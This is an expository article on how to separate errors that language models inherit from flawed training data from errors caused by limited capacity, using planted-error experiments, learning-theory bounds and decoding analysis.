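# Experimental designs for separating data-inherited errors from capacity-limited errors in neural networks

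## Inherited errors, capacity errors and what would tell them apart

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the program reproduces the patterns in a set of examples. When a trained network gives a wrong answer, the examples may have been wrong, or the network may have lacked the capacity to learn or work out the right one. The wrong answer often looks the same in both cases, so finding its source takes an experiment.

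In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, many people subtract $1.00 from $1.10 and answer 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, since a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. A language model that also answers 10 cents may have learned that answer from human writing in its training data, since the puzzle and its popular wrong solution are all over the web. Or it may have done the subtraction itself because it couldn't set up and solve the equation.

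*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested a series of OpenAI models on 150 newly written puzzles of this general type. The smallest models gave the tempting wrong answer less than 5% of the time and mostly gave irrelevant answers, such as "a lot". The largest GPT-3 models gave the tempting answer 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 55% for people, and GPT-4 never did. The rise looks like larger models getting better at copying errors from their training data, while the fall looks like a stronger model overcoming a capacity limit. But a model has to understand a question before the tempting answer can mislead it, so the error rate would probably rise somewhat with size even without copying. The models also differed in training as well as size, so the results don't rule out either explanation.

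### Two sources of error

A *data-inherited error* is an error a model makes because its training data contain that error, or a pattern that produces it. A *capacity-limited error* is an error a model makes because it has too few parameters, too little training or too little reasoning time, and would make even if its data were correct. Both definitions depend on what would happen if the data or the capacity were different, so examining the answer alone cannot show which kind of error it is.

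Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) made nearly the same distinction in *TruthfulQA*, which introduced 817 questions that prompt models to repeat popular misconceptions. GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. They attribute this error to poor learning, because there is no popular belief about the product for a model to copy. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered seven years of bad luck. They call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely in the model's training text.

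*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that limited capacity can cause errors even when the training text is perfect. One example is a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the two words before it. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both end in "out of", so the model has to treat them alike, and it will get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time.

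Capacity here covers three things that experimenters can vary separately:

- *Parameters* limit how much a model can store and how complicated a rule it can represent.
- *Training compute* is the computation spent on adjusting the parameters. A big model that stops training early may represent a rule in principle and still fit it badly.
- *Inference compute* is the computation spent on answering one question, and it grows with the amount of reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

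Kalai and colleagues give an example of the last. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at 1. They assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that R1 is the better model for the task. Much of the work on this question relies on an assumption like this.

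Raising one kind of capacity and seeing no improvement does not rule capacity out, because another kind may be the bottleneck. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a formula for a model's loss, its average penalty for predicting text badly. With the exponents abbreviated to *a* and *b*, it reads

L(N, D) = max(A / Nᵃ, B / Dᵇ) + H(Y | X),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of units of training text, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains because the prompt does not settle the answer. Only the larger of the two terms in the maximum counts. If scarce text is the problem, extra parameters do next to nothing. Note also that D measures the quantity of text and has nothing to do with its truth. A falling loss means a closer match to the text, errors included.

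### How a language model learns and answers

Training starts by splitting text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce this penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. A model achieves the lowest average penalty over a whole body of text, or corpus, when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that this objective therefore treats all training text equally and rewards likelihood, with no separate reward for truth.

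Suppose a corpus contains 100 solutions to the bat-and-ball puzzle, 60 ending in the wrong answer, "10 cents", and 40 in the correct one, "5 cents". The best-fitting model gives the wrong answer a probability of 60%. Extra parameters and longer training bring a model closer to 60% to the extent that they improve the fit.

A model answers a question one token at a time, adding each token to the text before producing the next. It can *sample*, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities, or use *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token. In the imagined corpus, sampling gives the wrong answer on about 60% of attempts and greedy decoding gives it on all of them. If 40 solutions were wrong instead of 60, sampling would err about 40% of the time and greedy decoding would never err. The same model can therefore have very different error rates depending on a setting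 chosen after training. The error rate under greedy decoding also depends on whether the wrong solutions in the text agree with each other or are spread over many different answers.

Sampling can also measure how consistent a model's errors are. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model at least 30 times in most of their tests. They divided its error into bias, which comes from a consistent wrong answer, and variance, which comes from answers that change between attempts. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance as a share of total error. More compute should remove human-like inconsistency that comes from a model's limits, but not inconsistency the model has learned to imitate. Hägele and colleagues say scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence, and their experiments don't show how much of what remains is imitation.

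### Causes that fit neither class

Some facts are missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Such an error can occur without any false date in the data, and more parameters would not have supplied the true one. For arbitrary facts of this kind, they prove a lower bound on errors after pretraining, the first stage of training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound assumes that the text is error-free and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. So a model trained on correct data still makes mistakes, and some of them are not caused by limited capacity either.

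*Fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, both adds and removes errors. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces some copied misconceptions, but the usual scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Where fine-tuning relies on people's ratings, the model can also learn the raters' biases. An assistant's error may therefore have entered after pretraining, and the absence of an error doesn't prove that the pretraining text was free of it.

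A model may also have a recall failure, where it has stored the right answer but fails to produce it when the question is worded differently from the training text.

Architecture is another possible source of error. Most language models process text from left to right, so each token can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that this alone makes anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, unavoidable. If they are right, neither corrected data nor a larger model of the same design would remove it completely. However, their theorems concern only whether the effect exists, and it may be a small part of the anchoring that researchers measure in practice. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) names pretraining data, architecture, and fine-tuning towards human ratings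 as the three root causes of human-like biases in models. It does not include a shortage of computation, which seems an omission given the letter-counting case.

Even correct data may pass a human mistake on to a model, just by reporting the mistake accurately. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave two models the abstracts of scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The stronger the loss aversion a paper reported, the more loss-averse the models' own choices were, although the papers describe loss aversion as a bias. The abstracts were in the prompt, not the training data, so the result only hints at what training does. It is still the reason the definition of a data-inherited error includes "a pattern that produces it".

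### Why the two sources overlap

A person who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem has usually stopped thinking too soon. If that person posts the answer online and a model learns it, the model inherits from its data an error that began as a limit on human thought. The model may have had enough capacity to answer correctly. Researchers therefore cannot determine where a model's error came from just by observing that it resembles a human one.

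Models can also make human-like errors without copying them. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that models, like people, reason worse when an argument's premises conflict with their expectations about the world. Models may copy people's bad inferences about such premises. Alternatively, they may develop a bias towards believable content because most text describes believable situations. This bias would help them predict text, just as it helps people reason about everyday life. The paper suggests altering the training data and objective to distinguish between these explanations.

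Greater capacity can also increase inherited errors, because a network too small to learn a false rule cannot reproduce it. Lin and colleagues therefore predict that larger models should make fewer errors of the multiplication kind and more imitative falsehoods. They call the resulting drop in performance as models grow *inverse scaling*. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models on logic problems. In the more capable models, a larger share of the wrong answers matched fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts. The correlation was modest (0.36), and they claim no cause. It could arise because more capable models copy human fallacies better, or because they make fewer unsystematic errors while the systematic ones remain.

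### A two-by-two example

The cleanest way to separate the two kinds of error is to vary model size and data correctness together. Experimenters train a small and a large model on each of two versions of the same problems. One version is correct, and the other contains *planted errors*, which the experimenters add deliberately so that they know the errors' form and frequency. The models trained on the correct version are the *clean-data control*, because any mistakes they make did not come from planted errors. The error rates below are invented.

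| | Clean data | Planted errors | Cost of planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Large model | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| Gain from capacity | 25 points | 5 points | |

Increasing capacity lowers error by 25 percentage points on clean data and by 5 on data with planted errors. Planted errors raise the small model's error by 15 points and the large model's by 35. Statisticians call this an *interaction* because the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Its size here is 35 − 15 = 20 points. Without it, the large model's error on data with planted errors would have been 5 + 15 = 20% instead of 40%.

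When model capacity and data quality interact, there is no single correct way to divide the error between them. Moving from the small model trained on planted errors to the large model trained on clean data removes 40 points of error. Enlarging the model first attributes 5 of those points to capacity and 35 to data. Correcting the data first attributes 15 to data and 25 to capacity. Both divisions are valid, so the amount of error due to the data can be stated only for a particular model.

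Suppose that only the large model trained on flawed data is available, as is normal with a commercial model, and its error rate is 40%. The planted errors account for 35 points of that if the same model would have had a 5% error rate on clean data, but only 2 points if it would have had 38%. The observed rate is the same in both cases. If the small model has a 45% error rate on the same flawed data, a reader might well conclude that capacity hardly matters for this task, even though greater capacity removes five-sixths of the error on clean data.

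Some people attribute errors to a cause from that one cell alone. In *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, Pelgrom and Grahn (2025) sorted the mistakes two models made in reading shop receipts, and put 103 of GPT-4o's 644 mistakes under "skewed training data". They used this category when the wrong word was clearly not a misreading of the image. That is a reasonable guess about where the word came from, but it is untested because they did not compare models trained on different data.

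The full design is expensive because every cell needs its own training run. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a study of cognitive biases, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) dismissed pretraining the same model on different corpora as too costly. They instead crossed two existing pretrained models with two fine-tuning datasets in a two-by-two design. This separates the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, but it can't separate the effects of data from those of capacity because the two pretrained models differ in size and design as well as in training data.

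Small models trained from scratch come closer. Krestnikov (2026) found in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that the right answer's share of the probability rose with model size from 64% to 99.7% on clean data, but stayed just under half at every size when a consistent false rule competed with it. The two sets of problems differed, so these figures can't be combined into one four-cell table, but they follow the same pattern as the invented example.

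### What each source predicts

When researchers can't run all four cells, they test one consequence at a time. The table gives the simple predictions for an error with a single source.

| Test | If data-inherited | If capacity-limited |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data, keep the model the same | Error falls | Error stays |
| Raise compute, keep the data the same | Error stays or grows | Error falls |
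| Compare with people's errors | Same wrong answers on the same questions | No match needed, unless people and model take the same shortcut |
| Test for the right answer | May be present alongside the false one, if the data held both | Absent, or reachable only with more computation |

The table's row on compute fits inference compute less well than the other two kinds. When Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to their puzzles, one GPT-3 model's tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. Correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, and the rest of the change was an increase in other mistakes. Writing out the working may have given the model computation it had lacked. It may equally have steered the model away from a reply copied from its training data, in which case an inherited error fell as compute rose, contrary to the table.

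The last row is the weakest of the four. Finding the right answer inside a model is evidence that the fact was not missing from its data, but a model can hold the right answer and fail to output it because of a recall failure, even if its data contained no false text about that fact. Failing to find the right answer proves little, since the test may have been too crude.

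## What learning theory predicts about copied errors

A language model fits its training text best by matching the frequencies in it. This rule has a short proof and lets us calculate how often a perfect imitator of flawed data would be wrong.

### Why training leads towards the frequencies in the data

Take a single question, and let pₖ be the share of its answers in the training text that are answer k. The model gives that answer the probability qₖ. Its average penalty, known as the *cross-entropy*, is

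L(q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ,

where Σ means adding up over all the answers. A model whose probabilities equal the frequencies has the penalty L(p), and the difference between the two penalties is

L(q) − L(p) = −Σ pₖ log(qₖ / pₖ).

Now, log t is never greater than t − 1, and equals it only when t is 1. Putting qₖ / pₖ in place of t gives

L(q) − L(p) ≥ −Σ pₖ (qₖ / pₖ − 1) = 1 − Σ qₖ ≥ 0.

The last step holds because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. So any set of probabilities that differs from the frequencies does worse than they do.

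If 60% of the training answers to a question are right and 40% are wrong, a model that assigns them those probabilities has an average log loss of 0.673. The loss rises to 0.984 if the model gives the right answer 90% probability, and becomes infinite if it gives the right answer 100%, because the wrong answers in the data then have zero probability. Training therefore pushes a model away from certainty even when the majority answer is correct.

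*LLM Biases* (2026) proves the same result for many contexts at once, where a context is everything that comes before the answer. The best-fitting probabilities in each context are the answer frequencies in that context. If careless forum posts mostly give the wrong answer and textbooks mostly give the right one, the model learns two sets of frequencies, and the style of the test question affects which one it reproduces. The proof also assumes that the model can set its probabilities for each context separately. Real models share parameters between contexts and often have to generalise to questions phrased in ways that weren't in their training data, which the proof doesn't cover.

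The result still provides a useful *frequency-matching baseline*, which is the score of a model that only reproduces how often each answer occurs in its data. If a model beats this baseline under plain sampling, something besides copying frequencies must be raising its score.

### How decoding changes the error rate

*Temperature* controls how a model chooses an answer from its probabilities. At temperature 1, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged. At a lower temperature τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours the likelier answers. Near zero, this becomes greedy decoding. The table gives the error rates of a perfect imitator of each of three small corpora, assuming that each answer is a single token.

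| Answers in the corpus | Sampling (temperature 1) | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, 40% one wrong answer | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 40% right, 60% one shared wrong answer | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 40% right, six wrong answers at 10% each | 60% | 27% | 0% |

The last two corpora contain the same number of wrong answers, and sampling produces the same error rate on both. Greedy decoding is always wrong on the corpus with a shared wrong answer and never wrong on the one with scattered wrong answers, because the right answer is still the most common one there. Krestnikov planted errors of both kinds, coherent errors that all follow one false rule and random errors that follow none.

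Greedy decoding is a poor way to measure what a model has copied. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) shows formally that when the true distribution contains more than one answer, any method that always gives the same output has infinite cross-entropy against that distribution.

The results in the table can change when answers are longer than one token. Suppose the six scattered wrong answers all begin with the same token and the right answer begins with a different one. Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so it picks the wrong answers' first token, which has a probability of 60% against 40% for the right answer's, and ends up wrong every time. So how much the errors overlap can depend on how the model splits text into tokens.

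### Where false data enter the theory

Learning theory has a standard way to divide up a model's error. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four predictors:

- *ideal*: the best possible predictor of the data
- *family*: the best predictor that the chosen type and size of model can represent
- *sample*: the member of that family that best fits the training examples
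- *trained*: the predictor that training actually produces

Writing E for a predictor's average loss on the distribution the data come from, the excess error is

E(trained) − E(ideal) = [E(family) − E(ideal)] + [E(sample) − E(family)] + [E(trained) − E(sample)].

The terms on the right are the *approximation error*, the *estimation error* and the *optimisation error*, each averaged over the random choice of training examples. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same split for neural networks, but measures optimisation error by the fit to the training examples.

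None of these terms measures error that comes from false data. The ideal predictor for the corpus with a shared wrong answer gives that answer a probability of 60% and has zero excess error. Counting inherited errors requires another term for the gap between the data distribution and the truth.

| Part of the error | What reduces it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | More parameters, or a better-suited design | Capacity, or architecture |
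| Estimation error | More training examples | Facts or patterns the sample doesn't settle |
| Optimisation error | More training compute | Capacity |
| Gap between data and truth | Corrected data | Inherited from the data |

The table has no separate row for inference compute. Inference compute probably belongs with approximation error, because a model that can write out intermediate steps can compute answers that it could not produce directly with the same parameters.

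The gap between data and truth can't simply be added to the other three amounts, because a capacity limit can hide part of the inherited error. Suppose a half-trained model gives each of the two answers in the shared-error corpus a probability of 50%. Its penalty is 0.693, above the minimum of 0.673, so it still has some excess error. Further training removes the excess and raises the rate of wrong answers under sampling from 50% to 60%.

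Rising error doesn't prove that a model is copying errors, because a larger model can also get worse by having too few examples for its parameters, even if every example is true. Bottou and Bousquet note that larger families of models typically have a smaller approximation error but a larger estimation error. For the simple linear models they analyse, one bound on estimation error grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of examples. Training a control on clean data at each size would show whether too few examples are causing the rise.

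### Errors that correct data leave behind

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues calculate how much error to expect from a model when its training data contain no errors, which is in effect the clean-data control. Their theorem rests on the idea that generating a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one.

They start with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E, and assume that the training distribution contains only valid ones. They then define a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test: it classifies a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

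generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of 2 comes from how much each mistake adds to the error rate in each task. When the model classifies an erroneous text as valid, it generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test.

When the model classifies a valid text from its training distribution as an error, it has given that text too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the texts it scores below the threshold have about the same total probability under the model as under the training distribution. Each valid text below the threshold gets at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, and errors account for the rest.

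A birthday the model has never seen is a good check on the theorem. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong, and the model gives every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the classification error rate is ½. The theorem then gives a generation error of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual generation error is 364/365, or 99.726%.

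The remaining quantity, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining should make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling all those probabilities up or down together. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it has a large δ and fits its training text badly. Fine-tuning can make a model less calibrated, so the theorem supports predictions about pretrained models much better than predictions about finished assistants.

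#### Facts that appear once

The rule that the error rate on birthdays should be at least the share seen once comes from applying this theorem to arbitrary facts. Such facts follow no pattern, so knowing some doesn't help with the rest. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version that left out prompts and "I don't know" answers.

Facts that appear only once in the training text indicate how much the text has missed, though they are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. If many birthdays appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. Alan Turing's estimator quantifies this by using the share of observations that occur once to estimate the probability that the next observation will be new. *Innovation* (2026) describes how a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements at a rate roughly equal to this probability.

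The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

generation error ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, N is the number of examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With s at 20%, perfect calibration and a million examples, the bound for birthdays is only about 8%. With a billion examples it is about 19%. The simple rule that the error rate is at least s therefore needs a very large corpus as well as good calibration.

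*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship on n-gram models, which include the trigram model. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This increase fits the theory, which allows the final rate to be well below 100% because miscalibration also rose.

In the same study, giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved the rate of false statements in some cases. So if an experiment corrects data by replacing false statements with extra copies of true ones, the error rate could fall because the corpus contains fewer false statements or because it contains more repetition.

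#### Poor models and false data

The truth of systematic facts, by contrast, follows from rules. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) draws on this distinction from the 2023 work. A model could in principle answer a multiplication question that never occurred in its training text. If it fails despite enough correct examples, the likely cause is what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, which either can't represent the rule or can represent it but has fitted it badly.

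For questions with C choices and exactly one right answer, they prove that

generation error ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × (lowest classification error the model family can achieve).

The trigram example has two choices, and no trigram model can classify the endings better than chance. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, and neither more text nor longer training can lower it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, match their two causes of error to the standard terms, poor models to approximation error and arbitrary facts to estimation error. They use invented references to distinguish the two. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on personal pages and in other people's references, so few of them should be facts seen only once in training, yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai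 and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database, which would make this a capacity problem rather than a gap in the data.

Some questions are too hard for any feasible model. The 2025 paper gives the example of decrypting a message without the key, which no realistic amount of computation could do, even with correct training data. It also lists *distribution shift*, meaning test questions unlike those in training, as a cause of errors. For example, a model may wrongly answer "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" because it rarely saw that question in training.

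Kalai and colleagues discuss false training data in one short paragraph of the 2025 paper, under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage out". They accept that models copy such errors and expect error rates on real corpora to exceed their bounds. They give no formula for the increase because they consider the parallel with ordinary classification self-evident. Their theory can therefore suggest how many errors a clean-data control should make, but not how many more a model would make after training on a particular set of falsehoods.

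### An early test with chess players

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a model trained on the work of a group of experts, each equally likely to have supplied any given example. The best-fitting model assigns each answer the average of the experts' probabilities for it. When the model samples from this average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best expert. At a low temperature it acts more like a majority vote, and can beat every expert if their mistakes differ.

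Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models with 50 million parameters on human games from the chess site Lichess. The training data contained only the text of the games, with no board, rules or player ratings. Each model was trained on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

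At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. As predicted, they surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. In games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points, but in some positions it rose by over 5. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder at an important moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

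The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its data at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves are less varied, so a vote has fewer scattered mistakes to remove. They found that variety fell as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500, but they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

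A capacity limit would also explain this result. None of the models got much beyond a rating of 1500, and all had the same number of parameters, so about 1500 may be the limit for a model of this size playing from text alone. Training a larger model on the same games would help decide between the explanations. The effect of temperature is ambiguous too, because a low temperature suppresses a model's own uncertain guesses as well as the mistakes it learned from players. The experiment supports the averaging theory, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from removing inherited errors.

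In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly. They invented facts about fictional people and places and gave each simulated expert a version in which some facts were wrong, with errors independent across experts. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on text by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. On average, 20 experts gave the true answer about each fact while the other 80 were spread over many false answers, much as in the corpus with six wrong answers.

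### Shared and scattered errors in real text

Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent and a majority vote can preserve them. In a further experiment, they found that a model could still do well if people wrote more often about subjects they knew. With enough such experts, its accuracy was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The proof in the chess study doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply each example.

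Real errors usually lie between the two extremes. People who forget to carry when adding 27 and 15 all get 32 instead of 42, while people who misread a digit get a variety of answers. If 40% of the answers in a corpus are right, a perfect imitator using greedy decoding gives the right answer when the most common wrong answer has a 35% share and the wrong one when it has a 45% share, even though 60% of the answers are wrong either way.

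No theorem gives those shares. Asking a model the same question repeatedly can separate consistent errors from varying ones, but the model's own limits affect both. To predict the inherited part, researchers need to count how often each wrong answer appears in the training text, or plant errors there.

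## Training from scratch on text with planted errors

The training text of a commercial model is usually secret and far too large to check for errors. Experimenters can instead write their own text, so they have planted every error it contains, and train a small model on it from scratch, meaning from random parameters. A control model of the same size, trained for the same time on text without those errors, shows which mistakes the model would make without the planted errors.

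### Random errors and coherent errors

Krestnikov wrote corpora of 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. One problem is to expand and simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15.

In the random-error corpus, one step contains a plausible error, and the errors follow no pattern across problems. For example, the last step might read 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the coherent-error corpus, every solution to the same type of problem applies the same false rule. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c turns 3 × (2x + 5) into 6x + 5, and subtracting 4x then gives a final answer of 2x + 5.

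The models follow the design of GPT-2 and have 3.5, 12, 26 or 86 million parameters. Krestnikov trained four copies at each size, starting from different random parameters, for 5,000 steps each. A step takes more computation in a bigger model, so training compute rose with size, and the effects of size and compute can't be separated in the results.

### Why pairwise accuracy flatters a model

Let c be the correct solution to a problem, and let f₁ to fₙ be all the false solutions that the error procedure could have produced for it. Krestnikov measures the share of probability that goes to the correct one:

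share = P(c) / [P(c) + P(f₁) + … + P(fₙ)],

where P is the probability the model gives to a solution. Each problem appears once right and once wrong, so the frequency-matching baseline is 50%, however many forms the errors take.

A more common measure, pairwise accuracy, is how often the correct solution is more likely than a single false one. This works well for a coherent rule, which allows only one false solution per problem, but it is misleading for random errors, because their probability is split among several false solutions.

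Suppose there are 18 possible false solutions. A model that matches the frequencies in its training text gives 50% to the correct solution and 2.8% to each false one. It scores 100% because the correct solution is more probable in every pair, even though correct and false solutions get equal total probability. A model that puts 90% of its probability on false solutions can also score 100%. If it spreads that 90% evenly, each false solution gets 5% and the correct one gets 10%.

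The effect on real models is large. The last column of the table comes from models trained on a related corpus with no false solutions.

| Parameters | Pairwise accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5M | 72% | 18.6% | 64.1% |
| 12M | 84% | 31.6% | 93.2% |
| 26M | 89% | 44.1% | 97.3% |
| 86M | 87% | 59.0% | 99.7% |

The smallest model, with 86M parameters, assigns more than four-fifths of the counted probability to false solutions. The share it assigns to correct solutions is only 9 points above the baseline. It looks fairly good at telling right from wrong when measured by pairwise accuracy, which is 87.4%, or 37 points above chance.

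### How much the models copied

When the false solutions followed a coherent rule, the 86M model gave the correct solution a share of 48.8%. Length explains part of the shortfall from 50%. The false solutions are about half a character shorter on average, and shorter solutions tend to get a higher probability because a model multiplies one probability per token. Among problems whose two solutions have the same length, the share was 49.3%. The model copied the false rule about as often as it occurred in the training text.

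The correct solution did better against random errors, getting 59.0%. Krestnikov found nearly the same figures on a second corpus, where each problem appears only once, with either a right or a wrong solution. There the correct solution got 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against a coherent rule. So the 86M model does slightly better than a perfect imitator when errors have no pattern, but sampling from it would still give a false solution about 41% of the time, counting only the solutions in the formula.

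The advantage persisted when random errors became more common. The 86M model scored 44.9% against a baseline of 33.3% with two false solutions for each correct one, and 36.1% against a baseline of 20% with four. By contrast, when Krestnikov used coherent errors and cut the correct solutions to 40%, 30% and 20% of the corpus, the smallest model ranked the correct solution first in only 28%, 15% and 10% of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is a fair measure for coherent errors because each problem has one false solution. However, it exaggerates small differences, since a model that imitated the corpus perfectly would score zero as soon as the false rule had a majority.

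The gap is wider when models write out their own solutions. After training on random errors, the 86M models factored correctly 70.4% of the time, compared with 38.3% after training on coherent errors. For differentiation the figures were 79.5% and 56.5%, and for equations 61.0% and 45.7%. Because random errors are scattered, a wrong answer is rarely the most likely one, so a modest advantage in probability can become a large one in written answers.

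Multi-step arithmetic is the exception. The models trained on random errors got none of it right, which Krestnikov attributes to models of this size being unable to carry digits reliably through long sums as they write. If that is correct, the errors are capacity-limited, and a model of the same size trained on clean data should also fail.

### What the clean-data runs add

The rise in the clean-data share with model size measures a capacity limit without any inherited error. Much of the probability that the smallest model lost is spread thinly over the 18 false solutions on the list. Its share was 95.1% when it was scored against only one of them.

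These runs show that a share below 50% in the other corpora is ambiguous, because a model that can't do the mathematics also scores below 50%. The smallest model's 18.6% against random errors therefore doesn't establish that it prefers falsehoods. Krestnikov points out that the 50% baseline describes a model that has no preference and can compute the correct answer. A share above 50% against random errors is still good evidence of a preference for the correct solution.

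A rough correction is possible for a later set of runs, in which Krestnikov trained both clean and flawed models on text from the same generator. Each flawed corpus had 500,000 texts, about half of them correct, and the test used about 2,500 problems absent from training. If a model trained on a flawed corpus learns from the correct half as well as the clean-trained model does, and otherwise just matches frequencies, its share against random errors should be half the clean-trained model's share. All figures below are for solutions of matched length.

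| Model | Clean data | Half of that | Random errors | Coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 86M | 91.0% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 52.4% |
| GPT-2 design, 202M | 92.2% | 46.1% | 48.5% | 51.9% |
| GPT-2 design, 413M | 93.8% | 46.9% | 51.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 design, 418M | 97.9% | 49.0% | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3 design, 474M | 97.2% | 48.6% | 54.9% | 49.9% |

On this test, the 86M model's 45.5% exactly matches the correction's prediction, so a capacity limit can explain the whole shortfall from 50%. The 474M model scores about 6 points above its corrected baseline. The correction is crude because the clean-trained models saw twice as many correct solutions and were probably better at the mathematics than the models they stand in for. The true baselines may therefore be lower, which would make the preference for correct solutions a little stronger.

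The two models each have just over 400 million parameters but differ by 4 points on clean data and by nearly 6 against random errors, so the newer Qwen3 design seems to matter. Krestnikov considers the result for the larger GPT-2 model inconclusive because its two copies scored 52.3% and 50.1%.

### Which errors models resist

Krestnikov first attributed the preference to compression. A model can store one rule compactly whether the rule is true or false, but it has to memorise patternless errors one at a time. If this is right, each extra false rule should make the false solutions harder to store and strengthen the preference for correct ones.

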